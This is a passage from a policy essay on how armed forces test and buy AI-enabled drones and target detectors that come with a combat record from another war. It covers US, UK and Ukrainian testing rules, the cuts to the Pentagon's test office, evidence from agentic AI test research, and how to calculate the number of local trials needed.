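His filters are meant for military lessons, but they also help sort AI products. Distance affects batteries and radio links, while jungle and monsoon rain change camera images. Political conditions determine whether allies will share labeled images. A detector trained on Russian armor would encounter Chinese vehicles and ships that were not in its training data. A system can pass one filter and fail another. Ukraine's drone boats, for example, helped drive the Russian navy from parts of the Black Sea. CNAS recommends such boats to Taiwan, and their record seems more relevant to Taiwan's needs than that of a drone trained to find tanks in tree lines.

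The United States built much of its drone fleet for counterterrorism in the Middle East and Afghanistan, where slow aircraft could circle for hours over people who couldn't shoot them down. Against a major power with modern air defenses and jammers, the same aircraft are easy targets. Turkey's Bayraktar TB2 helped to repel an attack on Tripoli in 2020 and destroyed Armenian air defenses in Nagorno-Karabakh the same year. It had some early successes in Ukraine too, but became much less useful once Russia had properly organized its air defenses. People pilot the TB2 remotely, so its decline was due to the improved defenses rather than to any fault in a learned model.

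### Failures without a count of uses

A field report can show that a failure happened, as with the Altius crashes in Florida, but not how often it happens. Two crashes in 10 flights would be a serious fault, while two in 500 might be acceptable for a cheap drone. Reports of successes have the same limitation, because a video of a burning truck shows one hit and none of the attempts that missed.

To compare a system's performance in two wars, a buyer needs its success rate in each. For Merops, the public record has only an approximate number of kills in Ukraine and the number of interceptors bought for the Middle East, which isn't enough to calculate a rate for either place. The balance of good and bad news can't replace a count of hits and misses, because makers publicize hits and soldiers with broken equipment have reason to talk to reporters.

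Users have to record the stage at which each attempt ended to find out whether the learned model failed. Even a complete count of uses and hits wouldn't separate the model's errors from other failures. Suppose a log of 100 launches shows 25 failures on the catapult, 30 lost links, 5 attacks on the wrong object and 40 hits. The hit rate is 40%, but the software chose the right object in 40 of the 45 launches that reached that stage, or 89%. A buyer with that log would know to replace the catapult and the radio before retraining the detector.

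## How armed forces test systems that arrive with a combat record

An army can find out how often a system fails by running trials before it buys or fields the system and recording where each attempt ends. But it may run fewer trials, or none, if the system has a strong combat record, so the testing rules for systems that come from another war matter a lot.

### Developmental and operational tests

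Developmental testing checks a system against its specification. The maker's engineers and government test centers do most of this testing under controlled conditions. They might measure how far a drone flies or how many parked vehicles its detector finds. Operational testing checks whether typical users can carry out a mission with the system in combat-like conditions. In the United States, separate organizations within the armed services, such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command, run the operational tests.

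Developmental and operational testing overlap. DAU's *Defense Business Systems (DBS)*, a guide from the university that trains the Pentagon's buyers, calls for actual operators to work through whole tasks in a controlled setting during developmental testing. The guide covers office software, but the same step might have revealed the trouble that the HX-2's pilots had with its rigid touch controls in Ukraine.

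Operational tests also cover the people and equipment around a system. For the cybersecurity part of these tests, the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023) requires representative users and a representative environment, which may include maintenance crews, the help desk and other systems that exchange data with the one being tested. Such people also contribute to a system's combat record, but a buyer doesn't get them with the system.

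Congress created the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*. The office approves test plans for major programs and judges the results independently of the officials buying the weapon.

Testing accounts for 21% of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft and 15% for guided weapons, according to a RAND report cited in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026). A buyer who skips trials because a system has a combat record therefore saves money as well as time.

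### Whether a new theater requires a new test

The US statute that Steckler quotes requires field tests of weapons "under realistic combat conditions" to find out whether the weapons are effective and suitable for typical military users. For the largest programs, the law also bars full-rate production until the first operational test is complete, and it bars the contractor's employees from running that test.

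The statute doesn't specify which war the conditions should resemble, so planners decide. Under DAU's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, they use an official threat assessment to choose a realistic test environment. They also test the system to at least the limits of its mission profile, which describes how forces expect to use it. A new opponent or climate should therefore change the test, but only if someone first updates the threat assessment and mission profile.

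The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires weapons with autonomous functions to be tested enough to give confidence that they will work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". A fully autonomous weapon, which can select and attack targets without further input from an operator, generally also needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding.

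A change of theater can matter under the directive in three ways:

- A modified version of an approved weapon needs a new senior review if its intended operating environment, targets, missions, algorithms or expected countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it.
- The service that owns a weapon must watch for changes in the environment that call for more testing, according to the fuller text in AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), an online archive of AI rules.
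- Commanders must use a weapon in a way that is consistent with its testing and approval.

None of these provisions automatically requires a new trial. The clause on new reviews covers modified weapons, so only the other two would seem to apply if the US Army sent an identical drone from Europe to the Pacific. Both let the owner or the commander judge whether the environment has changed enough to matter.

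Many of the systems sold on a record from Ukraine would not need the senior review. The directive exempts weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected, as the HX-2 does, and supervised systems that defend bases against incoming objects, a category that probably includes Merops. It still requires testing for both, whichever purchasing route the service uses. It doesn't apply to unarmed platforms or to software that isn't a weapon system, which excludes reconnaissance drones, damage maps and face recognition at a checkpoint. For exports, it refers to existing rules on technology security and disclosure and adds no requirement to test a weapon in the customer's theater.

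The deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent, but not the directive's testing requirements. Two of those requirements are especially useful for a system that moves from one war to another. Testers must confirm that developers can quickly reprogram the algorithms with new data, and after any later change they must check that critical safety features still work.

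These rules may soon change. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews thereafter, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* appeared. US Senator Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how a revision that compressed testing would prevent friendly fire and harm to civilians in host countries. He added that an adversary might deliberately trigger such incidents, because American forces could lose access to foreign bases as a result.

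Britain's main policy on military AI is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It covers AI across the armed forces, not only in weapons, so it applies to damage maps and targeting aids that the American directive leaves out. It mainly sets out who must manage a system's risks and how, rather than which trials to run. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) cites the ministry's definition of testing, which includes assuring that a system is "fit for purpose". A detector's purpose in Estonia differs from its purpose in Ukraine, so a British tester could reasonably ask for new evidence.

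Ukraine, which both makes and imports drones, took one to two years to test and approve an uncrewed system before 2022 and can now do so in as little as two weeks, according to Steckler. Soldiers then use the system on the front for which the government approved it and soon discover what the short trial missed. An army elsewhere that relied on Ukraine's approval would be relying on the short trial without that check.

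States that have joined the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, including Britain, Germany and Ukraine, must also determine whether a weapon new to them would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. This duty covers imported weapons as well as domestic designs, but the treaty doesn't require any particular trial.

### How a combat record enters a purchase

A combat record can help decide who may bid, earn a bidder points, or replace some tests. Published tenders that require combat use or give points for it are hard to find, but related rules show how a record can serve each purpose.

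Many buyers set a minimum technology readiness level, on a scale from 1 for a basic principle to 9 for a system proven in successful missions. A tender that requires level 9 favors products with a combat record, but the level doesn't show where the missions took place. Under NASA's systems engineering handbook, spacecraft equipment with a flight history drops to level 5 when it goes into a different design and environment, and stays there until new tests raise it. A military buyer could apply the same rule to a drone proven in another theater.

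In the first phase of the Pentagon's Drone Dominance program, companies competed for more than $1 billion in contracts. The Shrike 10 Fiber, made by Ukraine's SkyFall and its British partner Skycutter, won. According to Steckler, it scored 99.3 out of 100, over ten points more than the runner-up, on criteria that included ease of use and speed of production. Experience in Ukraine presumably helped its makers, but they still had to show the benefit in a contest against rivals, which is a better test than awarding points for the combat record itself.

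Hegseth's memorandum of September 28, 2026 on defenses against drones makes it easier for weapon safety reviews to reuse earlier work. A joint task force will keep a shared store of technical data, hazard assessments and approved safety measures for these reviews (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*). The memorandum also calls for a single process to grant an "authority to operate", a security approval for software and networks, in days or weeks instead of months. This faster approval is for "tested, validated systems", a phrase that does not specify where the testing took place.

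Reusing earlier approvals makes sense for properties that stay the same when a system moves. An interceptor's explosive charge is as dangerous to its crew in Texas as in Poland, and a flaw in its encryption is present in both places. But the share of its alerts that are correct may be quite different, so an earlier security approval is no reason to skip testing target recognition.

A combat record can also lead a buyer to make the first test too easy. Steckler attributes the Switchblade's poor performance in Ukraine to limited initial testing that had not prepared it for sophisticated jamming. Its maker disputes that it performed poorly. If Steckler is right, the Switchblade still needed testing against jammers after years of use in Afghanistan.

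### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

In May 2025, Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) allows the office 30 civilian and 15 military posts and calls the functions to be cut redundant, non-essential and not required by law. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year.

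The cut looks larger or smaller depending on the starting figure. The office had 94 people in post, 82 of them civilians, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), so the order removed about half the staff. A letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) uses authorized civilian posts, including empty ones, which fell from 126 to 30. It puts the overall cut at about 74% of staffing and almost 80% of the budget.

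The office also reduced the number of programs it planned to oversee from 251 to 152, according to *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* by POGO, a watchdog group that opposes the cuts. One program it dropped was the Army's new XM7 rifle.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the cuts a year later and found that they limit the depth and breadth of oversight (GAO, 2026). When work on a support contract stopped, staff had trouble getting test data for about two months, and they also lost some of the secure rooms they needed for classified work. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) quotes the auditors' concern that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls".

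The cuts matter particularly for fast purchases. The Pentagon's "middle tier" route lets the services skip some of the usual steps so they can field new equipment sooner. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that DOT&E's oversight list included only 15 of about 110 active middle-tier efforts in February 2026, even though the office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand this work. Staff told GAO that the services could use the route to avoid certain operational tests, which is a concern rather than a finding that they have done so.

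Foreign buyers also lose evidence, because an independent American report on a weapon can be the best public information they have if the Pentagon releases an unclassified version. The Office of Senator Warren argues that Congress has always intended the Pentagon to release one and that the Pentagon has understood this for more than 40 years.

### The argument over speed

Supporters of faster fielding argue that combat is the most realistic test and that delays lead to deaths. The MQ-8C Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, is a good example of a long program. The US Navy ordered it in 2012 to meet an urgent need. It first flew a year later, but the Navy didn't clear it for operations until 2019, and in 2024 decided to get rid of it. By contrast, the LUCAS attack drone, which a small American company copied from the Shahed, went from a contract in summer 2025 to combat against Iran in less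 than a year. Steckler says some American firms recovered from early failures in Ukraine by developing and testing their products at the front.

Delaying an upgrade for testing can greatly reduce the number of drones that reach their targets. Steckler cites a CSIS finding that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets in Ukraine from roughly 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army that launches 1,000 drones a month would have 750 reach their targets instead of 150. If the software worked as well in that army's own theater, six months of testing before the upgrade would mean 3,600 fewer drones reaching their targets.

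Hegseth has called the purchase of new weapons "unacceptably slow", according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a corrected version of Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum, dated November 5, 2026, tells officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction". Recording the risk of delay is reasonable, because a safety office otherwise hears mainly about the harm from approving too soon. But if nobody records the risk of a wrong approval as carefully, officials will have a reason to approve requests on weak evidence.

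Critics reply that faster fielding can leave troops with equipment that doesn't work. Steckler quotes two former Pentagon test directors who warned of "shiny new tools that fail when it matters most". In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, former officials say the cuts to DOT&E could speed up fielding but also remove an independent check. The Brennan Center says that many claims about military AI remain untested, and that errors can lead to attacks on civilians even when a person is supposed to confirm each target.

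Too little testing can also delay a system's use. During fighting with Yemen's Houthi forces in 2024, an American warship captain put off installing an AI-based software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. A defense official described the episode to Steckler, who blames a lack of doctrine and training. A convincing trial might have changed the captain's mind.

Ukraine's approach depends on conditions that many buyers lack. Its drones are cheap and plentiful, a person controls nearly all of them, and units can abandon a bad model within days. "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it," one soldier told Steckler. Steckler thinks this reasoning works for such drones but not for expensive or fully autonomous systems, where a failure has worse consequences. The approach also works poorly for an army at peace. If that army stockpiles drones based on a two-week approval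 abroad, it may not discover their faults until it goes to war.

Combat is a realistic test, but only of how a system performs in one war. It can't be repeated under the same conditions, and nobody can arrange for it to include the snow, jungle or decoys that a particular buyer cares about. Buyers also have options between a seven-year program and no test. A short trial in a place with the relevant conditions can provide evidence that years of combat elsewhere cannot.

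### What a test result covers

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that a claim about a deployed AI system holds only for the users, environments and conditions in which the system was measured. Their example is self-driving cars. California used to collect reports on how often test cars handed control back to a human driver. Readers used those rates to compare companies, although the state had never intended the reports as a ranking. The companies chose different roads, vehicles and ways of testing, so a company could look better by driving on easier roads.

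Dividing a system's combat failures by its number of flights doesn't show how it would perform in another war, because the failure rate also depends on where and in what conditions it flew. Lin and colleagues discuss a study that related crashes to distance over 7.14 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver. They write that comparing the cars with human drivers still depends on matching the places and driving conditions.

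They also note that the company operating a system usually has the most complete logs but has an interest in the result. They allow such evidence because outsiders may be unable to produce it, but they ask for open methods and independent replication where feasible. An army's contract could require the company to provide complete logs and let the army's own analysts check them. The Brennan Center questions whether even the Pentagon has enough access to the data behind some products.

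AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps and choose their own sources and tools, make the problem harder. In June 2026, the Pentagon launched Agent Network and promised to test it rigorously. Its agents will scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options.

Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented test practices and identified eight assumptions behind them, all of which AI agents weaken. Testers assume that they can put bounds on what a system might do, specify its inputs and know what it connects to. They also assume that it behaves repeatably, that its goals stay fixed and that old evidence stays valid. They assume that parts which work separately will work together, and that a person can supervise the whole system.

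Moving an AI agent to another theater could make its earlier test results less reliable. An agent that passed its tests in Europe might have different databases to search in the Pacific, so the system in use would differ from the one tested. If it keeps a memory, it could also carry over behavior learned in the first theater, even with no change to its software. Errors can also build up over a series of steps. If each of 20 steps is right 99% of the time and one mistake spoils the result, the final answer is right only about 82% of the time.

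Richard and colleagues conclude that existing methods can't support broad claims about how an agent system will behave, but that narrower claims are possible as methods mature. Testers could, for example, define a limited mission, judge the whole sequence of steps instead of only the answer, measure how much results vary between runs, and build in hard limits that the software enforces while it runs. Some evidence can come only from actual use, so the decision to field such a system has to stay open to revision. Their argument doesn't cover older kinds of machine learning. An image detector whose software stays fixed still satisfies most of the eight assumptions, so ordinary trial statistics work much better for it.

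### How many local trials are enough

Suppose a buyer wants to show that a drone steers toward the wrong object in fewer than 1% of attacks. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5% when *p* is 1%:

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) = 298.1

So the buyer needs 299 trials without a failure. A useful shortcut is to divide 3 by the failure rate, which gives 300.

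These trials support a claim only about the mix of conditions tested. If the buyer spreads 300 trials evenly over six conditions, such as snow, forest and night, each gets 50. A drone that never fails in five of them but fails 3% of the time in snow would have a 22% chance of passing. To show a failure rate below 1% in each condition, the buyer needs 299 trials in each, or 1,794 in all.

A rule that allows no failures can also reject good products. The table shows the effect of allowing a few failures in each condition and running more trials to keep 95% confidence. The last column is for a drone that fails once in 1,000 attempts, a tenth of the failure rate the requirement allows.

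| Failures allowed per condition | Trials per condition | Trials for six conditions | Chance that the good drone passes all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 1,794 | 17% |
| 1 | 473 | 2,838 | 60% |
| 2 | 628 | 3,768 | 85% |

The buyer has to choose the rule before the trial begins. If a supplier may repeat a failed trial of 299 attempts, a drone with a 1% failure rate has a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten trials.

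Live trials on this scale are expensive. Firing 1,794 Merops interceptors at the quoted price of $14,500 each would cost about $26 million, or 14% of the price of the 13,000 that the US Army bought. Testers can check recognition much more cheaply on recorded video or on flights without a warhead, and reserve live shots for testing the launch, the link and the strike.

But video frames are seldom independent. If a test uses 300 frames, 30 from each of ten flights, and detector failures within a flight have a correlation of 0.5, the frames provide about as much evidence as 19 independent trials (300 ÷ (1 + 29 × 0.5)). Even if all 19 succeeded, they would rule out only failure rates above about 15%. Ten more flights would add far more evidence than another 300 frames from the same ten.

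An army under attack may temporarily accept a weaker claim. If there are no failures, 59 trials show a failure rate below 5%, and 29 show one below 10%. A crew that can run 30 trials a day would finish either set in a day or two, which largely answers the objection that testing takes too long.

### When earlier results can count

A buyer can run fewer new trials by counting earlier ones, including failures, if the log is complete and both sets of trials use the same software version, threshold and definition of a failure. The condition being tested must also occur in both theaters, and the opponents there must use similar countermeasures.

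The buyer can decide this most easily one condition at a time. If four of the six conditions occurred in the source theater and complete logs show at least 299 failure-free trials in each, the buyer needs 299 new trials in each of the other two, or 598 instead of 1,794. Adding perhaps 30 local trials in each of the four familiar conditions would be sensible and would bring the total to 718. Thirty trials would usually reveal a large difference, such as a failure rate of 10%, but not a rise from 0.5% to 2%.

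Some statisticians give earlier results partial credit when conditions are similar but not the same. A buyer with 1,000 failure-free trials from the source theater might count each as a fifth of a local trial, which gives credit for 200 and leaves 99 to run. The fraction is a judgment, and setting it too high weakens the test. A drone with a true failure rate of 1% in the target theater would get through 99 trials without a failure 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. A buyer should therefore set the fraction before seeing the local results and also report those results separately.

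Published combat videos earn no credit under these rules, but a complete operational log may earn a lot.

### A workable order for a local trial

The cheapest step is to compare conditions. The buyer lists the terrain, seasons, sensors, targets, civilians and countermeasures expected where it plans to use the system, then marks which ones the combat record covers. The comparison shows where to focus the trials and may rule out a product before anyone flies it. Testers should take part at this stage. In a separate report, GAO recommended involving them in acquisition strategies, testing in repeated rounds and getting continuing input from users. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of the report's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

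Next, the buyer tests the product, as delivered, on local data that no supplier has seen. In the BRIGHT Challenge, scores on familiar disasters were a poor guide to which software would work best on new ones, so candidates should compete on local images. An army at peace may have few local pictures of its opponent's vehicles, but it can photograph its own roads, tractors and trucks at any time. Those photographs are enough to measure false alarms, which are likely to be the main problem where targets are rare.

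The sealed test should include people who try to fool the system, as an adaptive adversary would. Steckler recalls that US Marines got past an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. A few soldiers can run this kind of test with nets, plywood and a day to experiment.

The buyer can then reset the threshold for local conditions, using a separate part of the data, and retrain the model if that isn't enough. The full acceptance trial comes after these changes and needs fresh sealed data, because the earlier error rates don't apply to a new threshold or model.

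Allies should also compare their settings. According to Kreps (2025) in *AI on the Frontline*, NATO officials have acknowledged that members apply different confidence thresholds and operating rules to their AI systems. A detection rate measured at one army's threshold won't hold for an ally that uses a different one. Kreps suggests giving several units the same inputs during joint exercises and comparing their responses.

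An army can start fielding a system before it has passed trials in every condition. At first, the software might run in the background while crews work as before, so that the army can count its mistakes without acting on them. In the second stage, the software proposes targets and a person confirms each one. The army then allows more autonomy only in the conditions where the system has passed its trials, so a drone might steer itself over open fields but not over a town.

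Crews need to practice using a system when it is working badly. Kreps recalls that in 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Investigators concluded that the ship's Aegis combat system had worked as designed and that its operators had misread ambiguous signals under stress. Shorter fielding schedules leave crews less time to rehearse such situations.

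Monitoring then continues for as long as the system is in use. Kreps proposes recording the time, model version, threshold and supporting evidence for every AI-assisted recommendation. An army could use this log to decide when to investigate. For example, if it expects a failure rate of 1% and reviews 100 uses a month, it could investigate whenever it finds four or more failures in a month. This rule would cause a false alarm in about 2% of months, and it would catch a rise to 5% in the first month about three-quarters of the time.

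Test results should also expire. Richard and colleagues propose defining the conditions under which evidence expires and naming who is responsible for the uncertainty that remains. For a detector, those conditions could include a new software version, a different camera, a move to another region or the first sighting of a new decoy. The army would then repeat only the affected part of the trial, usually a few hundred attempts in one test condition rather than all 1,794.
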